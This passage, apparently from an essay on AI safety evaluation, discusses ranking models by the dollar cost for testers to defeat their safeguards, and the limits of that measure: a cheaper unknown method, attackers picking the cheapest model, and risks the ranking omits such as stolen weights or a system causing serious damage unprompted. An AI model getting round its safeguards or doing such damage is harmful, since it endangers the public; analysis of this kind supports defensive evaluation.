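A dollar means the same in every row of such a table. Readers can see that one safeguard costs twice as much to defeat as another without anyone having to decide how many points a B is worth. A second team could repeat the tests and see whether it got a similar price. Officials can also compare the price with what a lone criminal or a well-funded group could afford.

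The price doesn't measure risk, though. Doubling it won't halve the number of attacks, because the increase might deter nobody if the would-be attackers are rich, or nearly everyone if they are poor. The price is also that of the cheapest method the testers found. A real attacker may know a cheaper one, so the price is closer to an upper limit on the cost than to the cost itself. It can fall overnight if someone publishes a working method.

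The ranking leaves out how much a model could help an attacker once its safeguards had failed. A less capable model that is cheap to manipulate may be less dangerous than a more capable one that is expensive to manipulate. An average across the four models is also not very informative, because an attacker can choose among them. If two models could both do what the attacker wants, the attacker only has to pay the cost of manipulating the cheaper one, and better safeguards on the other don't change that cost.

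A leaderboard of this kind also covers only deliberate misuse through ordinary access to the model. A company could rank first on it and still have its model's weights stolen, or build a system that does serious damage without any attacker asking it to.
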